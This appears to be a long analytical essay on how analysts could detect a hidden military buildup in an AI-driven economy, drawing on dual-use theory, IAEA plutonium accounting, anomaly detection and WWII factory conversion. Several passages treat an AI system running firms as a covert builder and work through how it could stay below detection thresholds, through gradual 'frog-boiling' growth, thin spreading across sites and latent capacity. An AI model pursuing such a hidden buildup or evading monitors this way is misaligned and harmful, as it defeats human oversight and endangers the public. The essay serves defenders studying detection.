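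The same machines could also make it easier to prove that work is peaceful. Manufacturers already fit metal printers with sensors that send back data for commercial reasons. If honest nuclear firms shared those records, inspectors could follow each part from design file to finished object, and a programme that refused to join would stand out. But in an example Volpe gives, an inspector finds a file for printing a plutonium sphere, which the company claims is for an experiment. The inspector then knows exactly what the firm could print but not why it has the file.

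Volpe did not test any of this because there was too little public data, and he acknowledged that 3D printing may make no difference. Countries have long been able to make parts for uranium centrifuges in simple machine shops. His hopeful case also depends on unaltered records. In an AI-run firm, the software that schedules the printers might also keep the logs, so an inspector would need a second source, such as the weight of metal powder delivered.

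In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies distinguishability to foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt for many tasks. He rates how easily military and civilian uses can be told apart at each stage of the models' development and deployment. The rating is very low for algorithms, low for training data, and slightly higher for computing power, because the machines that make advanced chips are few and traceable. It is middling for software in use and high for military hardware.

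The ratings are low because a developer can train a model on general text at great expense and then cheaply adapt it to military work with a much smaller set of specialised data. Hickey proposes measuring the spillover as the ratio *y*/*x*, where a civilian improvement of *x* per cent brings a military improvement of *y* per cent. A ratio near 1 means that outsiders can hardly separate the two. In 2024 he judged the ratio low, because armed forces had barely begun to use such models and civilian ones were not reliable enough for combat.

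Hickey rates hardware high because it is specialised. Aegis, an American missile-defence system, can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. Hickey reports that Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it posed little problem for Russian missiles. He therefore thinks limits on weapon platforms are more workable than limits on AI models, though he also suggests banning models with especially dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves, and letting states test one another's models. Limiting hardware instead of models would suit OpenAI, which sells models and where Hickey worked, but his preference follows from his ratings. The case for limiting hardware would fail if hardware became as general as software, which makers of general-purpose robots are trying to achieve.

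### A ship, a drone, a robot and a solar plant

Vaynman and Volpe judge that cargo ships are easy to tell from warships and have many uses. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 support the first point. They limited battleships without any inspections, because intelligence services could see what a yard was building. But only ships that fight can be told apart this way. A freighter carrying an army's lorries looks like any other freighter, and the yard that built it may be able to build warships too.

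Small drones belong in the dead zone because both farmers and infantry use them, and cheap commercial models can do military work with little alteration. Vaynman and Volpe grade early drones as distinguishable and change that grade only from 2006, so a few decades of ordinary commercial development can be enough to make a technology's military and civilian uses hard to tell apart. The explosive charge is still a sign of military use, but it is a separate object and may be in a different town.

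Humanoid robots are harder to place. One that carries an army's supplies could be an ordinary warehouse model, while one built for combat would have visible weapons and hardening. On balance, military and civilian humanoids are hard to tell apart, mainly because their purpose depends so much on software. But humanoids are still rare and have few uses, so inspecting a few thousand of them would reveal little else to a foreign state. In that respect they resemble nuclear technology, for which states have sometimes accepted intrusive inspection. If robots spread through the economy, they will move into the dead zone, where a technology is both widespread and hard to classify as military or civilian. Inspections would therefore be easiest to agree on now, but almost nobody is worried enough about humanoid robots to ask for them.

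A solar plant's electricity could run a bakery or a shell factory equally well, so the plant's purpose is very hard to tell. Its integration is mixed. Civilians and armies both use power widely, but an inspection would reveal few secrets, since the panels are ordinary products already visible to satellites. It most resembles chemical technology, where foreign inspections threaten trade secrets more than military ones. States could accept inspections of the plant, but inspectors would learn almost nothing about its purpose, which depends on who uses the power. An observer would learn more by checking whether the declared customers could use that much power.

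### Predictions, and cases outside the theory

The theory predicts that more goods will enter the dead zone as AI spreads through industry. Integration rises as the same software and robots are used in mines, farms and barracks. Distinguishability falls wherever one general machine replaces several specialised ones. A lathe built to bore artillery barrels is recognisably military, but a robot cell that bores both artillery barrels and pump housings is not.

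The rockets show that military and civilian uses can also become easier to tell apart. The Soviets put missiles in silos to protect them, and incidentally made them easy to recognise. A government that wanted to reassure others could do something similar on purpose, for instance by making all its weapons at marked sites with their own power supply. But a government that was cheating could also mark a few sites and hide others. Marking sites therefore reassures others only if a second, secret set of plants would be expensive to run, and running one would become cheaper in a fast-growing economy.

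For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on how the technologies may be used instead of trying to limit what each state owns. They admit that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for cyber attacks, but for a buildup it means losing all warning time.

Neither dimension measures quantity. An observer can know that a robot is probably civilian without knowing whether ten million of them are more than the economy needs. The drone and the robot carry no mark of their purpose, so an observer still has to compare their numbers with a baseline.

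The theory also assumes that the hidden builder is a state, which can sign an agreement, admit inspectors and weigh the benefit of an opponent's restraint against the loss of its own secrets. An AI system working through companies does none of this, and governments cannot negotiate with a builder they have not yet noticed. The defenders' task is easier in one respect, because a government can inspect a drone factory on its own soil without showing a rival anything, which mostly removes the disclosure problem that ruins treaties. Firms would still resist for fear of leaks to competitors, and if the companies were spread over several countries, each government would again have to decide how much to tell the others.

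The detection problem remains, and AI-run firms make one part of it worse. Every method here relies on inferring the purpose of whoever controls the equipment from its appearance, location and use. An investigator could interview an AI-run firm's beneficial owner, read the business plan and correctly conclude that the owner wants only to sell warehouse robots, but still be wrong about what the robots are for, because the AI may have a different purpose.

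## Statistics: finding a buildup against a moving baseline

Even when an analyst can't tell what individual machines are for, she can check whether a country has more of them than its businesses need. She forecasts how many robots legitimate firms should own, then estimates how many exist, perhaps from sales of the motors and gearboxes that every robot needs. The estimate minus the forecast is called the residual. Because no forecast is exact, she investigates only when the residual passes a threshold based on the usual size of her errors.

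Call the legitimate stock *C* and the standard error of the forecast, as a fraction of the stock, *s*. If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of two standard errors gives a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time. An analyst who sees only the total will then usually miss any hidden stock smaller than

2 × *s* × *C*

With 10 million legitimate robots and an *s* of 5 per cent, that is 1 million robots. After three yearly doublings there are 80 million legitimate robots, and an equally skilled analyst can miss 8 million.

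A hidden stock below the threshold can still set off the alarm. Half a million would do so about one time in six, and a million would do so half the time, because the forecast is as likely to be too low as too high. The chance of an alarm reaches 95 per cent at about 1.8 million.

An *s* of 5 per cent is also optimistic for a boom. Misdating a count by one month changes it by less than half a per cent if the stock grows by 5 per cent a year, but by 6 per cent if the stock doubles every year. The survey behind the American input-output tables is done every five years, and an economy that doubled every year could grow 32-fold before the next one came out. Forecasters also disagree about the growth rate, mainly over bottlenecks and how quickly firms would adopt robots. Ten million robots would become 80 million after three years if the number doubled every 12 months, but 35 million if it doubled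 every 20 months. An analyst who did not know which doubling time to believe would have an error many times larger than 5 per cent.

### Fixed and relative forces

If the size of the force needed stays fixed, it becomes harder to detect as the economy grows. A million robots are at the detection threshold when there are 10 million legitimate ones, but when there are 80 million, the same million amount to a quarter of a standard error.

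If defences grow with the economy, the attacker needs a force equal to some fraction *k* of the legitimate stock *C*. That force escapes notice only if *kC* is smaller than 2*sC*, and the *C* cancels out. With a forecasting error *s* of 5 per cent, a force larger than a tenth of the legitimate stock exceeds the threshold whether the country has 10 million robots or 80 million. This attacker benefits only if *s* is larger. At 10 per cent, for example, a force of up to a fifth of the stock could go unnoticed.

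Many real cases would fall in between. Suppose an attacker needs 2 million robots today but could hide only 1 million. If defences double every two years and the civilian stock doubles every year, the number it needs and the number it could hide would both reach 4 million after two years. After that, it could hide more than it needs.

### Plutonium: a fixed requirement in a growing industry

The clearest example of a fixed requirement is a nuclear weapon, which needs the same few kilograms of plutonium however large the nuclear industry becomes. Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel to extract its plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian plants in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and its basic method is bookkeeping. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal closing stock. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA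 calls any difference "material unaccounted for". The difference should be zero where a plant handles countable items, such as sealed fuel rods. Some difference is normal at a reprocessing plant, because liquids and powders stick to pipes and end up in waste, and no instrument measures them perfectly.

The IAEA's target is to detect a loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly one bomb's worth, within a month. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated whether it could do so at a large plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, sets out the calculation for Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Measurement errors at such plants were about 1 per cent of the plutonium passing through, and 8 kilograms was about 0.1 per cent. The smallest loss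 that the accounts could be expected to reveal was

*E* = 3.29 × *δ* × *A*

where *δ* is the relative error and *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through between two stocktakes. The formula is the robot threshold with stricter terms. The number 3.29 is twice 1.645. One 1.645 keeps false alarms to 5 per cent, and the other ensures that the alarm sounds for 95 per cent of losses of size *E*. With one stocktake a year, *E* came to 246 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs.

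That result implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) cites a lower figure from Japan's power companies, 6.6 tonnes at full capacity, which lowers *E* to 217 kilograms, or 27 bombs' worth. On Miller's figures, the loss of a single bomb's worth would trigger an alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing. By the same formula, a plant with a 1 per cent error and a yearly stocktake can meet the 8-kilogram target only if it handles less than about 240 kilograms of plutonium a year.

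A study in the files of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found the same dependence on size when a diverter took material slowly. Inspectors met their detection goals at a plant handling 1,500 kilograms a year only if its designers added special features, and plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kilograms would need further improvements. *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing And The Problems Of Safeguarding*, a report by the US congressional auditor, the GAO, had also concluded that someone could divert enough material for a weapon and go undetected for a long time.

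At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder built up inside the equipment, and by 1994 the operator could not account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium. Its instrument for measuring the stuck powder had an error of around 15 per cent, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing and asked the operator to cut the equipment open. The operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and by November 1996 had reduced the unexplained amount to under 10 kilograms. This is not evidence that anyone took plutonium, but it shows how long an innocent discrepancy can last. Lyman cites this and similar cases as reasons to doubt that the agency acts on discrepancies in time.

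The IAEA later stopped using *E* as a formal goal. Lyman suspects that this concealed how poorly the accounts performed, though others described it as a step towards stricter standards. The 1 per cent figure dates from the 1970s and nobody has revised it, but evaluators can still use it as an outer limit, according to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). Modern plants may well do better, but according to the glossary, the chance of detecting a diversion within the unexplained difference is low at plants with very large throughput.

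More frequent stocktaking would help, because less plutonium passes through between counts. A weekly balance at Rokkasho would lower *E* to under 5 kilograms. Miller saw this, but a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate what was in the pipes while the plant ran. Random errors in these estimates would partly cancel over 52 weekly balances, cutting the standard error for the year from 75 kilograms to about 10. Consistent errors, such as those from a tank gauge that always reads 1 per cent high, would not cancel.

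According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), the IAEA concluded in June 2026 that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, having found no indications of diversion or undeclared activity. There is no particular reason to doubt this conclusion, but the accounts of a very large plant could be consistent with it even if a few bombs' worth of material had gone missing. Confidence has to come from other checks, such as seals and cameras, and from what inspectors know about the country.

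Robots would be harder to account for than plutonium. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) counted about 25 nuclear fuel-cycle plants operating worldwide in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, and inspectors had legal access to many of them. No agency counts the world's robots, and a count accurate to within 1 per cent would be extraordinary.

### Flagging factories

An analyst who distrusts national totals could test individual factories instead. Suppose a country has 100,000 factories, ten of which are threatening, and a test correctly flags 95 per cent of the threatening ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It will flag 9.5 threatening factories on average and about 2,000 harmless ones. Threatening factories are so rare that only about one flag in 210 is right, even with a test this accurate.

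The IAEA's advisers recommended a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, each round of checks would produce about one false alarm across 25 plants and 5,000 across 100,000 factories. Kuperman and his co-authors write that where alarms are often false, operators learn to ignore them or even switch the equipment off, which makes detection less likely. Lyman thinks the nuclear agencies worry too much about this, since the public has accepted many more false alarms at airports for the sake of security. But a false alarm at an airport takes a few minutes to clear with a handheld scanner, whereas clearing a factory might take a team several days.

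Now suppose inspectors can visit 500 sites a year and the number of factories grows while the number of threatening ones stays at ten. The table gives the average number of threatening factories they would visit in a year under different ways of choosing sites.

| Factories | False flags | Found by visiting 500 flagged sites at random | Found by visiting the 500 most suspicious sites |
|---|---|---|---|
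| 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| 200,000 | 4,000 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| 800,000 | 16,000 | 0.3 | 6.8 |

If inspectors can make only a fixed number of visits and treat all flags alike, each doubling of the number of factories halves the number of threatening ones they find. If the number of threatening factories doubles too, inspectors find as many as before, but half as large a share of them. Inspecting the most suspicious sites first finds far more, and growth then reduces detection only slightly.

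The last column generously assumes that the suspicion scores of harmless and threatening factories both follow bell curves. Real industry contains many more outliers than a bell curve predicts. Among 800,000 factories, the 500 strangest would include plants with broken meters, bankrupt owners and clerks who type in the wrong units. A hider who knew roughly how the score worked would also try to make its factory ordinary, because the score depends more on that than on whether the factory is harmless.

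### Anomaly detectors when normal keeps changing

Banks, hospitals and power companies already use software that learns what normal data look like and flags whatever departs from them. It works badly when what counts as normal changes. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) uses the term "drift-anomaly ambiguity" for the difficulty of telling whether a run of unusual readings is a fault or the start of new normal behaviour. A buildup inside a boom would break the assumptions behind two kinds of method, because methods for finding anomalies have tended to assume that the background is steady, and methods for detecting a changing background have tended to assume that anomalies are rare.

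*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) measured how much accuracy a fraud detector lost over four successive periods, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of frauds the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that was trained once and never updated fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retraining on newer data helped at every stage but did not stop the decline, and the best score in the last period was 0.22. Some of the decline may have come from a change in the base rate, since the share of fraudulent records fell from 3.49 to 3.13 per cent at the same time as the largest drop in F1.

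In the largest recent comparison, detectors that learned from an initial stretch of data and then stayed fixed were on average 64 per cent more accurate than detectors that kept updating. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 fixed detectors and ten updating ones on real measurements from 17 collections, including heart monitors, industrial sensors and card payments. On 75 series whose background clearly shifted, most of the updating detectors lost less accuracy than most of the fixed ones, but the best detectors were still fixed.

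The researchers suggest two reasons that also apply to industry. Most updating detectors look for isolated odd readings, so they miss a long run of readings that are each only slightly odd, which is what a gradual buildup would produce. And some fixed detectors still do well when the background drifts steadily, perhaps because they have learned the shape of a pattern and not its level. National statistics would be harder to monitor in one respect, because a sensor can supply thousands of readings an hour and a statistical office may publish one figure a month. The detectors also weren't tested against anyone trying to evade them.

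*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tests how slowly a change must happen to pass as normal. Hong trained simulated walking robots and a model that predicted each robot's next sensor reading, then corrupted the readings a little more at every step. Three kinds of detector monitored the predictions for growing errors. Below a certain rate of corruption they almost never raised an alarm, and above it they almost always did. This threshold varied with the detector, the noise and the robot, but a larger prediction model hardly changed it. None of the detectors caught corruption that rose and fell in a regular cycle, however strong it was. A rough equivalent would be a robot fleet that leaves civilian work for an exercise every spring and returns each time, then one year leaves and does not return.

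In one simulation, a one-legged hopping robot fell over about 25 steps after a moderate corruption began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps to raise an alarm. That robot often fell over even without corruption, so the result may not apply widely. But a buildup could also be finished before it was detected if an analyst needed two years of figures to be sure and the hider needed only one. Hong's work is a preprint on simulated machines, and methods in this field are uneven. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) reports that researchers have no standard way of evaluating drift-detection software and that present comparisons may be unreliable.

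Hong's corruption followed a formula, but someone deliberately hiding a buildup can choose the rate of change. Computer security researchers call this kind of gradual manipulation a frog-boiling attack, after the story that a frog will stay in water that heats slowly. *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) describes an attacker who disrupts a network while always staying within the system's limit for rejecting data.

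In the robot example, suppose the analyst abandons her original forecast and each year predicts twice the last count, with an alarm at 10 per cent above the prediction. The attacker adds enough robots every year to make the count 5 per cent higher than predicted.

| Year | Predicted count | Actual count | Legitimate robots | Hidden robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 21 million | 20 million | 1 million |
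| 2 | 42 million | 44.1 million | 40 million | 4.1 million |
| 3 | 88.2 million | 92.6 million | 80 million | 12.6 million |

The hider ends up with more than 1.5 times the 8 million robots that would have set off an alarm against a correct original forecast, because each year's hidden robots become part of the next year's baseline. The analyst's best defence is to combine small deviations across years. If the errors are independent, four results in a row that are each one standard error too high add up to two standard errors. A cumulative test would therefore just reach the threshold in the fourth year, when the hider would have about 34 million robots.

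### Narrowing the margin

Analysts can detect a smaller buildup by averaging several independent estimates of the same quantity. If four estimates of the robot stock have unrelated errors of 5 per cent each, their average has an error of 2.5 per cent, and the detection threshold for a stock of 10 million robots falls from 1 million to 500,000. If all four depend on the same growth forecast, an error in that forecast affects them all, and averaging doesn't remove it.

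Comparing records kept by different parties can do more than averaging them, because someone hiding a buildup would have to falsify all of them consistently. The IAEA compares what one plant says it shipped with what the next measures on arrival, and operators' declarations with its own inspectors' measurements. A shipment comparison gave the first warning of a leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, in 2005. A broken pipe had spilled liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The warning came only after eight months, and confirming the leak took another month, even though nobody was trying to hide the loss. Four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had said that the plant's near-real-time accounting was fully operational. Records would also stop being independent if one AI system ran both the supplier and the customer, so the most useful records would come from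 outsiders such as an electricity company or a port.

**Ratios.** Parcels delivered per warehouse robot should stay roughly the same even if the economy doubles, so an analyst can track that ratio without forecasting growth. Adding a million stored robots to a working fleet of 10 million would lower it by about 9 per cent. If the ratio normally varies by 2 per cent, the detection threshold falls from 1 million hidden robots to roughly 400,000. The threshold still grows with the fleet, reaching about 3.2 million at 80 million robots, because using a ratio reduces *s* but not *C*.

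The ratios also go out of date. If machinery's share of output rises sixteenfold, as in Binder's model, an analyst using last year's ratios might flag half of industry. A group hiding a buildup can also avoid detection simply by having its robots deliver parcels until it needs them. The buildup then consists entirely of latent capacity, and nothing looks wrong.

**Site-level data.** Suppose the 10 million robots are spread evenly over 100,000 factories, 100 to each. A hidden million is 10 per cent of the national total, but if it sits in ten factories, each holds a thousand times the normal number. To make each site look ordinary, the hider must spread its robots more thinly, and that exposes it to random inspection. The IAEA has a formula for how many of *N* items inspectors must check to have a good chance of finding at least one of *D* bad ones:

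*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *β* is the chance of missing them all. To have only a 5 per cent chance of missing all ten threatening factories among 100,000, inspectors must visit almost 26,000. If the hider uses a thousand factories instead, 300 visits are enough. Doubling the number of factories in the country would double the number of visits needed in either case.

How an industry grows therefore matters as much as how fast. If it adds factories of the same size, the smallest detectable surplus of robots at each one stays the same, and the difficulty is the number of sites and false alarms. If it builds larger factories, a larger surplus can go unnoticed within each one's margin of error, as at a large reprocessing plant.

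Spreading a buildup across many sites used to carry another risk, because each extra site needed managers and workers who might talk. An AI-run firm could open a thousand sites without a thousand managers knowing their purpose. Its landlords, delivery drivers and neighbours would see only ordinary robots doing ordinary work. The formula assumes that an inspector who walks into a threatening factory will recognise it, and that may be its weakest assumption when the machines are general-purpose.

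## Historical record: turning civilian factories to war production

When a state's latent capacity for war production lies in civilian factories, analysts have no surplus to find, so other states get only as much warning as the conversion takes. The best-documented conversion, by American car makers between 1940 and 1944, took much longer than its keenest advocates had promised.

### The Reuther plan

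In May 1940, as Germany overran France, President Franklin Roosevelt asked for 50,000 new military aircraft. The official air force history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, puts the aircraft industry's capacity that summer at 15,000 a year. Car makers looked like the obvious source of help. *Arsenal in Transition*, a US Army strategist's study of their conversion to war production, reports that they employed about 516,000 people and sold 3.7 million cars in 1940 (Wanek, 2026).

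In a December 1940 radio talk (*Speeches; Aircraft Production*, 1940), the union leader Walter Reuther said that the car industry was using only half its capacity over the year and could adapt the other half to make planes. The Auckland Star (1940) reported the promised output as 500 fighters a day after six months' preparation, or about 150,000 a year. The United States made about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, its peak year, although many were far larger than fighters.

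Critics doubted that idle car plants had the right equipment. Defence experts quoted in the Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941) called the scheme impractical because nobody could find enough aluminium or machine tools (the lathes, presses and grinders that cut and shape metal). *Debate; Reuther Plan*, an article kept in Reuther's papers, called the figure of 500 planes a day ridiculous. It argued that Detroit lacked some of the necessary tools and skills, and that Ford's first tests of aircraft engines showed that car workers struggled with the fine tolerances.

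Wanek reports that early estimates of how much of the car industry's plant capacity could be converted ranged from 15 to 50 per cent, with the car makers' own figures at the low end. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later testified that the car makers had supplied inaccurate data. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they did so on purpose, but a Senate committee noted that they changed their minds about convertibility only after the government had made it impossible to go on building cars. The estimates varied this widely even though the government could survey the plants and question their owners, which a foreign analyst trying to measure latent capacity could not do.

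The critics were mostly right about the aircraft. By October 1941, car companies were due to do 62 per cent of their defence work in new government-funded plants and only 38 per cent in converted ones. They could make trucks and jeeps in their existing car plants, but bombers and tanks needed larger, stronger buildings with a different layout. Even Thorpe's list of wartime car-industry conversions in *The American Warfare State* marks several of the 1944 aircraft plants as new construction. The list also includes real conversions, such as that of a Connecticut piano company that made gliders.

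### The end of car production

Car makers had little reason to hurry. Sales were recovering from the Depression, and tools for making weapons would be of little use after the war. In April 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was running the government's production effort, persuaded the car makers to agree to cut output by about 20 per cent. After a quarrel between two agencies, the cut became compulsory and rose to 43 per cent for the year from August. The new War Production Board did not order an end to civilian car production until January 1942, after Pearl Harbor and 20 months after Roosevelt's request, and the order took effect only once firms had met that month's quotas.

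Conversion then looks very fast. Defence work in the industry grew by 46 per cent in two months, and by July about 95 per cent of the industry was on war work. That is close to Reuther's six months. However, firms had been designing tools and building plants since 1940, and the 95 per cent figure measures what they were working on, not what they were delivering. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) dates the peak of American arms output to late 1943 and early 1944, about two years after Pearl Harbor.

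### Willow Run and the Detroit Tank Arsenal

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft the way cars were built. A *Chronology* of the plant dates Ford's involvement from 21 February 1941, when the Army Air Corps sent the company a letter of intent for the B-24, a four-engined bomber. Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941 and completed its first B-24 almost 17 months later, on 10 September 1942. Production peaked at one bomber every 63 minutes in March 1944, nearly three years after groundbreaking.

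The slow part was raising output after the first plane. The journalist Don Sherman dates that plane to August 1942 and reports that Ford completed 56 bombers that year, 31 in January 1943 and 190 in June. The government had planned for 200 complete planes a month, plus 150 sets of parts for other firms to assemble. In August 1943 the air force was still confronting Ford about missed schedules.

Other new plants took about as long. On the day of Pearl Harbor, none of the factories that the government had authorised since June 1940 to build combat planes had produced one, and none reached full production before 1943. Aircraft firms had also enlarged their existing plants, and production in the first year of the war depended on these. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history, adds that Ford started production later than most other airframe makers because car manufacturing methods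 were hard to adapt to aircraft.

Chrysler built tanks faster in a plant designed for the purpose. Knudsen chose a new building because he doubted that car plants could handle the work and did not yet want to restrict civilian production. Construction of the Detroit Tank Arsenal began in September 1940 and finished in April 1941, and the plant was fully operational by early 1942. American factories made 331 tanks in 1940, about 4,000 in 1941 and almost 25,000 in 1942.

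The comparison isn't quite fair to Ford, since a B-24 bomber had over a million pieces and an early light tank had about 14,000. But it is evidence against the idea that conversion is always faster. For a complex weapon, a builder with money might do better to put up a new factory than to convert a civilian one. In a boom, a new factory would also attract less attention than a car maker that stopped making cars.

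### What set the pace

Floor space limited aircraft production less than the early arguments suggested. By the end of 1942 it was clear that the industry would have enough plant to meet its targets, yet deliveries still ran late. The official history attributes the delays to poor management and shortages of labour and materials, among other things. That December, four new bomber plants were working at a fifth of their capacity or less. Robots might put up buildings faster, and a booming economy would have more empty halls to rent, but neither would have done much to raise output at underused factories.

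Tools caused more delay. In 1940 about 200 small firms made most of America's machine tools. They averaged fewer than 100 employees each and feared bankruptcy if they expanded and orders then stopped. Tools took six to twelve months to deliver, and manufacturers often ordered them late because they settled the main contract before agreeing contracts for tools. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools just to make aircraft engines. In late 1943 Chrysler's engine plant in Chicago still lacked about a quarter of the 7,000 tools it needed.

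General-purpose robots would replace some of this equipment but not all of it. The Detroit arsenal needed about 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures, which hold a part in position while someone works on it. A robot that can see and grip could do without many of the fixtures, but it would still need a machine tool to bore a gun barrel. Modern computer-controlled tools can switch from one part to another when someone loads a new program. The boom itself might help a buildup more than robots would, because if machinery grew to a sixth of output, as it does in Binder's model, a buyer would wait less for tools and its order would look less unusual.

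Ford's slow preparations sped up production later. One giant fixture at Willow Run did nearly 100 operations on a wing section in hours, compared with 19 days at Consolidated, the company that designed the B-24. Flexible robots without such equipment would probably start sooner but reach a lower peak output. That would suit someone who wants a few thousand weapons quickly better than a country preparing for a long war.

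Design changes disrupted production. Ford received 372 modifications to the first B-24 design, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. That is only about a year's work for 170 people, at a plant that later employed more than 42,000. The changes did more harm by disrupting the sequence of work, because a change to one part could upset the whole line. The steel dies that Ford used to shape parts made changes even harder, according to the Detroit Historical Society's *Encyclopedia of Detroit*. Ford eventually saved up changes and introduced them between batches.

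Manufacturers had asked the government to freeze designs, and the Air Corps considered it, but crews in the Arctic, the desert and the Pacific needed different aircraft. The air force let factories produce a standard model and set up separate centres to alter it, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. AI engineers could redraw a part overnight and robots could shorten the retooling, but some of the changes needed would still become clear only in combat. A hidden builder would have no combat experience to learn from, so it could freeze its design and produce quickly, but it would be relying on a weapon untested in battle.

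AI would save the most time in staffing factories. *The Production Record* cites a study that found the time needed to expand management was one of the main limits on wartime growth. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 at the end of 1943. AI managers could be copied, if the systems were good enough to run a factory. Robots also wouldn't need housing, which was scarce around Willow Run, a plant far from Detroit. Police evicted workers who were camping beside the plant in August 1942, and the first public dormitories opened only in February 1943, 22 months after groundbreaking.

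Workers also had to learn the job. Boeing's Seattle plant used 35,400 hours of labour to make a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. Some of the improvement came from experience and some from deliberate changes. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) used monthly data on aircraft plants to estimate that productivity rose by about a third of a per cent for every extra 1 per cent of demand. He based the estimate on national demand for each type of aircraft, such as bombers, because the military gave more orders to plants that were already improving. The gains were mainly in plants already running near capacity, which had the strongest reasons to change their methods and outsource work. Robots could pass on one plant's improvements to every other plant at once, but somebody would still have to discover them, and simulation might replace only part of that work.

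Material shortages are the hardest to fix with better planning. In November 1942 a lack of steel tracks left more than 10,000 tanks unfinished. The War Production Board first asked manufacturers to report their needs every quarter, found this too cumbersome, and in 1943 switched to giving the armed services fixed amounts of scarce metals to distribute. AI planners might have found the workable system in weeks, but they could not have supplied nickel that nobody had mined. Someone building up production in secret also could not order other firms to go without it.

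### Faster conversions since 2020

Simpler products have taken far less time. China made about 20 million face masks a day before the coronavirus pandemic. Its national planning agency reported output of 116 million on 29 February 2020, which it said was twelve times the figure for 1 February. That comparison overstates the increase, since many factories were closed for the New Year holiday at the start of the month, but output still rose about sixfold from its pre-pandemic level in a few weeks. Car makers including BYD and SAIC-GM-Wuling set up mask lines that month. The work needed little precision, and the main shortage became the filter fabric inside the mask.

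Ventilators are closer to weapons in complexity. General Motors announced a partnership with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker, on 20 March 2020. The first machines left a GM electronics plant in Indiana in mid-April, and the two companies finished a federal order for 30,000 around the end of August. GM started with a working design, a partner that understood it, and workers and floor space that the pandemic had left idle. In the Second World War, by contrast, Ford had to work out how to build bombers on an assembly line while it was still constructing the factory.

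Russia has used civilian premises for weapons more directly. In July 2023 its state television showed the drone maker Zala assembling Lancet attack drones in a former shopping centre. Zala used the building's floor space, electricity and loading doors, and brought in everything else. This is the easiest kind of conversion because small drones need no heavy presses or reinforced floors. A concealed plant could use the same kind of building.

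European rail and car-parts plants are converting more slowly. In February 2025 the tank maker KNDS agreed to take over Alstom's train factory at Görlitz in eastern Germany and make parts there for tanks and other armoured vehicles, while Alstom planned to continue building trains into 2026. Later that month the arms company Rheinmetall said it would switch two of its car-parts plants, in Berlin and Neuss, mainly to defence work. Conversion is slower partly because, in peacetime, these firms have existing orders to finish and jobs to negotiate, and nobody has ordered them to stop civilian production.

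Wanek expects the same division in a future American mobilisation. He thinks converted firms could make whole vehicles, small-calibre ammunition and commercial drones, but should supply only parts for fighter aircraft, warships and advanced missiles. He doubts that converted lines alone could produce many of the most advanced weapons. Warning time should therefore be shortest for simple weapons that are useful in large numbers.

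### What an outsider could have seen

An observer following the Willow Run bomber plant had plenty of warning. The table lists each sign, how long before the first bomber in September 1942 it appeared, and whether a hidden builder with a robot workforce would leave the same sign.

| Step | Date | Months before first bomber | Visible with a hidden, robot-run builder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt asks for 50,000 aircraft | May 1940 | 28 | No, it would announce nothing |
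| Air Corps sends Ford a letter of intent | February 1941 | 19 | Only through a leak |
| Ford breaks ground | April 1941 | 17 | Yes, as one new factory among many |
| Compulsory cut in car output begins | August 1941 | 13 | Probably not, if industry is growing fast |
| Civilian car production ends | Early 1942 | 7 | Only if the builder needs the whole industry |
| Workforce reaches 22,000 | June 1942 | 3 | No |

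Groundbreaking is the only step that would certainly remain visible, but it would not show what the factory was for. The earliest useful sign would probably be an order for special tools, because tool makers know what their machines are for. In 1940 they had to know six to twelve months before delivery. An outsider would need access to the tool makers' order books to see such an order, and a builder that owned its own tool maker would leave none.

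Falling civilian output was a strong sign of a military buildup in 1941 because steel, tools and skilled workers were scarce. By the end of 1942 the American government had issued about 60 orders restricting nearly 1,000 consumer products, and the change was obvious to anyone trying to buy a car. If output in an AI-driven economy is doubling every year or two, a buildup can draw on the growth while consumers still get more goods than before.

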